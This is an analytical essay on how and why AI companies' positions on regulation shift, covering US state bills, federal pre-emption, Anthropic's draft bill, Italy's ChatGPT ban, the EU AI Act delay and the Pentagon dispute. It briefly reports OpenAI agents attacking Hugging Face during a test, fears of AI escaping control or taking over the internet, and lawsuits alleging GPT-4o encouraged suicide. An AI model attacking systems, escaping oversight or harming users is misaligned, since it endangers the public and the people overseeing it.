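Much of the cost of following a rule is the same whatever a company's size, so it falls hardest on new companies. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, told Congress that initial compliance with the EU's AI Act costs more than $200,000 and that a start-up at the earliest funding stage has about $50,000 a month (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Documents for the Record*, 2025). Compliance would therefore use up four months of its money. For a fast-growing company, a delay may matter more than the cost, because a rule that holds up its product for six months can drive users to a rival.

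Once a company is dominant, a rule can help it by hurting smaller competitors. Suppose a new audit requirement costs every developer $10 million a year. The largest company has $10 billion in revenue, so the audits take only 0.1% of it. A dozen small rivals with combined revenue of $300 million can't afford the audits and close. If the largest company picks up half of their business and keeps a fifth of that revenue as profit, it gains $30 million a year from a rule that costs it $10 million.

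A dominant company may also prefer one national law to many local ones. Suppose it expects five states to pass laws that would each cost it $6 million to follow. A national law that overrides them and costs $8 million would save it $22 million. If it expected no state laws, it would be better off without a national one. Its support for national regulation therefore depends on what it would face without a national law, which states can make worse by moving to pass their own laws.

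The Brookings commentary *The tragedy of tech companies* describes how tech companies in the United States changed their position on regulation. For over a decade, they argued that digital services were different and that public interest rules would hamper them. Federal agencies and Congress largely agreed, so states began to write their own rules. The companies then went from "do not touch us" to "we need uniform rules", by which they meant weak rules that would override the states' rules.

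The commentary covers phone and cable companies as well as Google and Facebook, and the older companies don't fit the life cycle explanation. AT&T and Comcast had been large for decades when they began asking for a federal law on net neutrality, the equal treatment of internet traffic. They asked because the federal regulator had scrapped its own rules and 36 states had proposed replacements. Old and young companies changed their positions at about the same time, which suggests that the proposed state laws caused the change, not the age of their products.

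### Facebook's calls for rules

In its early years, Facebook preferred to regulate itself. From 2009 it let users vote on changes to its terms, but the result was binding only if 30% took part. Fewer than 1% did, and the company abolished the votes in 2012. In 2011 it asked the Federal Election Commission to exempt its small political advertisements from the requirement to disclose who paid for them. The commissioners could not agree on an answer.

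Facebook resisted regulation more openly as it grew. It lobbied European governments while they were drafting the GDPR, and in 2018 it gave $200,000 to a campaign against a proposed privacy ballot measure in California. It dropped its opposition that April, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

In March 2019 Zuckerberg wrote in the Washington Post, "I believe we need a more active role for governments and regulators." He asked for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move personal data between services. He also praised the GDPR and hoped other countries would copy it, so that the rules would not vary by country and state.

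Facebook's lobbying spending in Washington rose from $12.6 million in 2018 to $16.7 million in 2019. When California's privacy law took effect in January 2020, the company maintained that it did not need to change its tool for tracking people on other websites, because the law did not count such tracking as selling data. The next month it published proposals for regulating online content, which Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, dismissed as too weak. Zuckerberg's list of proposed regulations had also left out competition law, which threatened the company most. Facebook later funded American Edge, an advocacy group that campaigned against antitrust bills aimed at large platforms.

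The GDPR's effects help explain his praise for it. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, and that Google's share of the remaining use grew. Large suppliers coped better than small ones, as in the audit example. Facebook had also paid to comply in Europe already, so a similar law elsewhere would have cost it less than it would have cost competitors that operated only in America.

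Facebook fits the life cycle well up to 2021. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and work with President Trump against governments that were, in his view, going after American companies. More than three billion people a day were using Meta's apps by then, about a billion more than in 2019, yet the company had returned to resisting regulation. The change of government explains this much better than the age of the product does.

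### OpenAI before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Six months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. The request came too early to fit a cycle in which companies begin by avoiding rules, but it fits the idea that leading companies want licensing, since OpenAI led its market from the start and a licence requirement would have made it harder for rivals to catch up.

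OpenAI was less enthusiastic about particular laws than about regulation in general. In 2022 it lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose models such as its own as high-risk under the AI Act, according to documents that Time magazine published in June 2023. This was before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before the public relied on any of its products. In May 2023 Altman said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days.

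Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. He now said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, and he asked for one light federal framework. In March, OpenAI had suggested that companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should get relief from state laws.

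### The fights over state laws

The first serious test of the companies' positions came in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

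The House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, an extreme form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Ten-year ban on state laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Had asked for relief from state laws |
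| Google | Opposed | Took little public part, but trade groups that represent it lobbied against | Lobbied for it, according to press reports |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after it had passed | Lobbied for it, according to press reports |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Opposed |

In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks. Two former employees responded that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, then opposed it once there was an actual bill. OpenAI's argument would be more persuasive if there had been a federal bill of similar strength for it to support.

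Some start-ups, like large companies, wanted to stop the states. In a letter collected by the House committee, dozens of AI start-up founders supported a ban because states had proposed more than 600 AI bills in 2025. Engine added that each new or amended state privacy law costs a start-up $15,000 to $60,000. The founders' companies were not dominant and most had few users, so their letter again shows that a company can want uniform rules at any stage of its life.

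OpenAI, Google and Meta each opposed or tried to change at least one of two California bills that would have burdened them, SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 exempted models that were cheap to train, and SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies that wanted rules to keep out start-ups would have had little reason to support either bill, so these fights don't fit the idea that large companies seek regulation to hurt smaller ones.

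Congress took up pre-emption of state AI laws again in 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would require independent audits and incident reports from large developers and set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

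OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal framework, with audits and evaluations for severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint looks like a list of obligations but is a sequence of steps, and that OpenAI did not state their prerequisites. A company can propose demanding rules without taking on much of a burden if nobody can yet apply them.

### Political money

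Some people in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in promised funding. It favours a national framework over state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. Meta set up its own committees, including one for California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

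These donations are better evidence of what the donors want than their speeches are, because donating costs money. They are less reliable as evidence of a company's position, since Brockman gave his own money and OpenAI did not formally contribute to Leading the Future. Political spending is also a clear example of instrumental power, which a company can use whether or not anyone depends on its product.

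### The call to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went first with an essay. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed by that evening, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

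In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI, and that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that a more capable group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others.

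Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that companies need not wait for it, and that pacing did not mean stopping. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also report that Amodei wanted the American government to exempt safety talks between leading companies from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind such a waiver.

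Self-interest could explain the statements in several ways. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and was about to sell shares to the public, and that a slowdown would help the leader stay ahead. But Musk's company was behind, and a slowdown by the leaders would help it catch up. Because self-interest could explain the statements of leaders and laggards equally well, it does not tell us much about either.

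Politics is a more specific explanation. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise the world would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when companies come to control the decisions of the regulator that supervises them.

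Sacks's test is fair, though he had a political interest in discrediting the proposal. Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale for the rest of the year, saying the company had too much safety work to do. That looks costly, although Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic has since brought in the evaluators. Neither step alone shows that either company trained its next model more slowly.

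### The White House Accord

The companies had asked for a slowdown. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted the idea and attacked Anthropic. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI).

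The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

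President Biden had obtained similar promises from seven AI companies in July 2023, and others joined later. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced one more signatory, Apple, about nine months after Biden signed an executive order on AI. Several of the same companies signed voluntary commitments under a president who wanted binding rules and under one who didn't, most likely because signing requires little of them and pleases whoever is in office. A signature is therefore poor evidence of what a company would accept in law.

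### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill allows an unusually direct comparison between a company's public statements and its private requests. Anthropic had been building a reputation as the company most willing to accept regulation.

Under the draft AI safety bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to Congress, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on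 the results.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

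That clause would let a company use dependence as a legal argument. The court would have to weigh D from the first section, what the country would lose without the model, but not B, the harm that blocking it would prevent. A model that hospitals and banks relied on would be harder to block than an equally dangerous one that few people used. The company's lawyers could present evidence of how many people relied on the model, so the company would not need to threaten to leave.

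The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but it sets standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Hashim, who edits a publication on AI policy, finds the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risk of AI escaping control or automating its own development, but weaker overall. He attributes this to Anthropic's wish to protect itself from an administration that had already targeted it.

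Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft bill translated existing proposals into legal language, did not include everything the company wanted, and was written before any decision on how to legislate for pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company may circulate a bill that falls short of its ideal, but thinks this one was a poor starting point for negotiation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft.

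Anthropic then publicly called for stricter regulation. In January 2026, Amodei thought transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this speed limit internally. He also notes that Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and would take control in January. The proposal may reflect Amodei's growing concern, the reaction to the leak, or the prospect of a Congress more willing to regulate.

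### Which explanations fit which changes

Fear of state laws best explains the campaign for pre-emption. OpenAI asked for it in March 2025, six months after the veto of SB 1047, while states were introducing hundreds of bills. Phone companies, social networks and start-ups had also responded to state laws by asking for pre-emption. That fear explains much less about the September 2026 proposal to slow down, because a company that only wanted to escape state laws had no need to make it.

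The change of government could explain the companies' harsher tone in 2025. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, and Altman told the Senate soon afterwards that licensing of the kind he had once proposed would be disastrous. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047 while Biden was still president, and in September 2026 the companies moved away from Trump's position, which they would not have done if they were simply following the government.

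Competition with China became a more prominent argument after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower price. This competition gives companies a reason to oppose rules that delay releases, but little reason to oppose whistleblower protection or the publication of safety plans, so it can't explain resistance to every part of SB 53. In 2026, Amodei still thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

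The evidence that companies were sincerely alarmed is strongest for September 2026. The Hugging Face attack gave them a new reason for alarm, and the leaders who responded included Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sincerely alarmed companies can still act in their own interest, and Anthropic's draft shows that the same company can ask for more caution in general and more protection for itself.

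**Dependence** has the weakest record of the five explanations for why companies change position. Google and Meta, with billions of users, took almost the same view of SB 1047 as OpenAI, which had about 200 million weekly users. Anthropic had far fewer and was more favourable, but its founders were worried about AI safety, which would explain its position at any size. When it became a leader in 2026, it publicly asked for stricter rules, whereas the dependence explanation predicts more resistance.

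### What a general call for regulation is worth

Companies that want strict rules have a reason to say they support regulation, but so do companies that hope to avoid strict rules. Suppose that 30% of companies want strict rules, and that 90% of those publicly call for regulation, as do 70% of the others. A public call for regulation then raises the probability that a company wants strict rules only from 30% to about 36%.

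Suppose a company endorses a specific bill that would cost it money and might actually pass. If 60% of companies that sincerely want regulation would do this but only 5% of the others would, the endorsement raises the chance that the company is sincere from about 30% to about 84%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the details of an endorsement matter. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was stronger evidence of sincerity than Altman's 2023 testimony, although SB 53 cost Anthropic less than a stricter law would have because it required much that Anthropic was already doing.

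Opposition to a particular bill is ambiguous because a company may sincerely believe the bill is badly written. Comparing the company's objections with the amendments it requests helps clarify its motives. If legislators make those changes and the company still opposes the bill, its original objections were probably not the real reason for its opposition. Anthropic, by contrast, softened its position on SB 1047 after getting many of the changes it asked for.

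### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could record each company's position on each bill, from strong opposition to strong support, and have people who do not know the company's position rate how strict the bill is. They could then compare positions with the company's number of users and its market share in that year. A simple version of the model is:

position = company effect + bill effect + β × reliance on the company that year

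The company effect captures lasting differences between companies, such as Anthropic's founding concerns. The bill effect captures whatever influences all companies alike on a given bill, such as who is president or how close China is to catching up. β then measures whether companies whose user numbers grew faster than their rivals' became more or less hostile to bills of similar strictness. If β is close to zero, reliance probably does not drive their positions.

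Each rival explanation would leave a different trace in the same data:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Positions change as a company's own users grow, whichever party governs |
| Change of government | All companies change together soon after an election |
| Competition with China | Opposition rises after Chinese advances, mainly to rules that delay releases |
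| Fear of state laws | Support rises for federal bills that override the states, but not for other federal bills |
| Sincere alarm | Support rises after serious incidents, including for bills that would be costly |

The main difficulty is that there are few companies to study. Four companies and ten bills would give only 40 observations, and each company has had only one history of growth. Adding social networks, ride-hailing firms and cloud providers would help, but the laws that apply to them differ so much that strictness would be harder to judge. Companies' positions are also hard to determine. Federal lobbying reports name the bills a company worked on but don't have to include which side it took, and many companies leave their opposition to trade groups. California's records are better because the legislature's bill analyses list registered supporters and opponents.

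No published study appears to have tracked how AI companies' positions on regulation change as use of their products grows. The closest, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, recording the evidence each commenter cited and what kind of organisation it was. Businesses offered less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material.

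The comments companies submit to agencies would be a good place to start tracking how their positions change, since many companies sign them and agencies publish them with dates. Researchers would also need private drafts when they leak, as Anthropic's did. Nothing in its comments or essays suggested that it wanted courts to weigh the harm to users before blocking a dangerous model.

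## How far people, firms and governments rely on frontier AI, and whether it shows in bargaining

Anthropic's draft bill proposed that a court weigh what users would lose before it blocked a dangerous model. The developer's lawyers would probably start with figures on how many people use the model. Those figures are large, but they are weak evidence of how much anyone would miss that model.

### How many people and firms use AI

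ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). By October 2025 OpenAI counted 800 million, and more than a billion people now use AI tools.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The Census Bureau counts each firm equally, whatever its size, which may explain why its figure is lower than Gallup's. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had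 not grown.

Software firms rely on AI much more. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on an Anthropic securities filing. Few other firms are likely to use AI as heavily, because Anthropic builds the tool and its engineers get new versions first.

In August 2026 the US Defense Department added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a portal where staff could already use Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official refuses to see staff whose work has not been through AI at least once. If staff need such an order, they can evidently manage without AI. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said it did in 20 minutes what took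 four hours on government systems. That official would miss Claude badly, although part of the gap arises because the portal doesn't let staff build agents or connect it to their email.

### Use and dependence

Suppose a firm gains 100 a year from using AI. What it would lose depends on how many suppliers disappear together. The numbers are invented:

| What the firm loses | What it would use instead | Value it keeps | Annual loss |
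|---|---|---|---|
| Its own supplier | A rival's model | 95 | 5 |
| Every American supplier | A Chinese or European model | 70 | 30 |
| All AI | Its old methods | 0 | 100 |

Usage figures come closest to measuring the last row, but a company that threatens to leave a country can impose only the first. The firm using its model would also pay a one-time cost to switch, perhaps 20, to rewrite its instructions and test the new model. A government that restricts exports can impose the second row, whatever its companies want.

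Close competition and falling prices keep the loss in the first row small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users value the leading models about equally. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. A firm that loses its preferred model can therefore usually buy last year's abilities from another supplier for very little.

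Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the loss in the second row. A supplier cannot take back a copy that a customer has downloaded, though the customer still needs computers to run it. These models remain behind the best closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

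The gap may be smaller for office work than for hacking, which is a demanding test. Estimates of the gap also depend on who makes them. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments*, American government testers put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American leaders, while DeepSeek put it about two months behind, based on its own tests.

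Switching may become harder as AI products do more. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that it opened to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, can send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Moving to a rival agent means reconnecting those accounts and teaching the new agent the user's habits, which is much more work than typing a question into a different chatbot.

### Investment as a source of structural power

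Officials may fear losing the AI industry's spending more than losing its products. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) gives the economist Jason Furman's November estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so 0.6% is about $180 billion, close to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's estimate of what chatbots are worth to American consumers.

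The gain is modest for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. This is because companies spend most of the money on imports. Furman also called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The end of the boom would hurt the economy, which as a whole does not yet depend on it.

Officials may nevertheless hesitate to pass a strict rule for fear of setting off a stock market crash, even if no company makes a threat. About half of Furman's total comes from the stock market, which can fall the day a government announces such a rule, long before any company cancels a data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the leading AI companies are commercially fragile because they have borrowed far ahead of their earnings.

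Fragility also limits what the companies can threaten, because a company that needs its investors to believe in rapid growth can't easily stop building to punish a government. Some voters also oppose the investment. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an American survey in which opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, so a politician in some districts might gain votes by turning one away.

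### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

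On 11 April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, let them correct or erase false information, and ask users to confirm their age. Most of these changes were due by the end of the month. OpenAI made them and restored the service on 28 April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to measure how losing access to a chatbot affects programmers' work. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, and used the change in the other three countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, while less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce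 something on the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were poorly equipped to spot.

An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had instead reported that among programmers attached to an organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) used a matched sample of open-source programmers and found that Italians' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The studies disagree even on whether beginners were better or worse off, but all of them found small or brief effects.

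Italian programmers could still use AI during the ban. It did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found some evidence that Italians used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing one convenient tool, as in the first row of the table above, rather than losing AI altogether.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect among Italian companies. Firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% on the stock market during the ban. Lost work cannot explain a gap of that size, because a firm whose output dropped by 6.4% for a month would lose only about 0.5% of its output for the year. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules to come, or something else may have hit the same firms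 that spring.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later paper by the same researchers (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues), found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts did. This is better evidence of lost work because the paper compared analysts who covered the same company.

Bertomeu complained that the regulator had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials", according to his university's news service (WashU, 2023). The regulator's independence probably made the ban possible. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, criticised the decision, but the regulator did not need his approval. The case supports Culpepper's argument that independent regulators can resist popular companies more easily than politicians can.

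OpenAI had little money at stake in Italy. When the authority fined it €15 million in December 2024, the company objected that this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the relevant period, which implies revenue of under €1 million. But the same privacy law applies across the EU, and other European regulators began coordinating their own inquiries during the ban. Italy could block the service with little political damage because Italians did not depend on it much, and OpenAI complied within a month because the European market is large.

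### Threats to leave Europe, and products that arrived late

A few weeks later, Sam Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the AI Act. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, accused him of attempting blackmail, and Altman withdrew the threat within days.

OpenAI's threat to leave Europe failed both tests in the first section. The company would have given up a very large future market, and ChatGPT was only six months old, so Europeans could expect rivals to replace it soon. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June included new duties for the developers of general-purpose models. It did not classify such models as high-risk by default, a classification that OpenAI had privately asked legislators to avoid a year earlier. Private lobbying seems to have served the company better than the public threat.

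Companies have had more success, or at least less embarrassment, delaying new products. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023 while it answered questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its AI features in Europe because of the Digital Markets Act, and most of them reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

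Delaying a product's launch causes less anger than withdrawing it, because nobody depends on a product they have never used. A delay also costs the company less, since it gives up only revenue it has not yet earned. Delays influence officials by making them fear that their country will fall behind. This fear is closer to hope for investment than to dependence, and that hope influenced the AI Act more than Altman's threat did.

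### Why the EU delayed parts of the AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and was due to apply in stages. Its strictest rules for ordinary businesses cover high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and they were due to apply in August 2026.

The retreat began in February 2025, when the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, saying that legislators were unlikely to agree on it. That same week, JD Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible for technology, denied that the Commission was responding to American pressure and said it wanted to help European companies compete.

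That July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months for most uses and by a year for AI built into products such as machinery. Parliament and the member states agreed in 2026 on new dates of December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The main practical reason officials gave was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. They also cited compliance costs and Europe's weak competitiveness.

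The late standards were a real problem, since companies cannot easily follow unfinished rules. But the EU could have kept the deadline and enforced the rules gently at first. It chose a long delay because leaders feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Hopes for investment therefore explain the delay best, and American pressure probably contributed. Dependence explains much less, since the companies that asked for a pause mostly wanted to build or adopt AI more quickly and did not argue that Europeans could no longer do without it.

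The companies that build frontier models also gained less from the delay than European businesses did. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, including safety duties for the most capable ones, took effect in August 2025 as planned. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused.

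In a study described in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue that such arrangements make companies "co-stewards" of the rules that govern them. Public authorities need the companies' computing power and expertise to work out what a risk assessment should contain. Although the companies did not write the code alone, since independent experts drafted it after hearing from nearly 1,000 participants, a regulator that cannot test a model without its developer's help depends on the developer even if no voter uses the product.

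### When OpenAI retired GPT-4o

The strongest public display of attachment to an AI model came in a dispute between users and a company, with no government involved. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested online, and some described losing a friend or a creative partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

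In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again and organised petitions, but the company removed it on 13 February. In 2025 OpenAI could keep its subscribers happy by leaving the old model running, but now so few people used it that the company had little to lose by angering them.

These users missed GPT-4o's particular warmth, which no competitor could copy exactly, even though ChatGPT and its rivals offered more capable models. Their attachment combined dependence with affection, which Culpepper and Thelen say together give a company unusual political strength. A regulator who had ordered the same removal would have faced the same anger, and OpenAI could have encouraged it.

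A regulator might have wanted to intervene because families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves. The people most attached to a model may be the ones a rule most needs to protect, so their objections are a poor guide to whether the rule is wise. Dependence explains the first reversal, but only a small group was dependent, and their influence over OpenAI lasted only about six months.

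### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic reversed the usual roles, because the government wanted fewer restrictions on AI and the company wanted to keep them. Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks. Anthropic wanted the terms to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes".

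In January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a contractor through which the military used Claude, whether the model had been used in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, feared that a future refusal by the software could endanger troops, and told Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, about his concern. Michael recalled "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

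The Pentagon had no substitute for Claude ready. Before a February meeting between Hegseth and Amodei, a defence official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model on classified systems, and that a senior official conceded replacing it would be massively disruptive.

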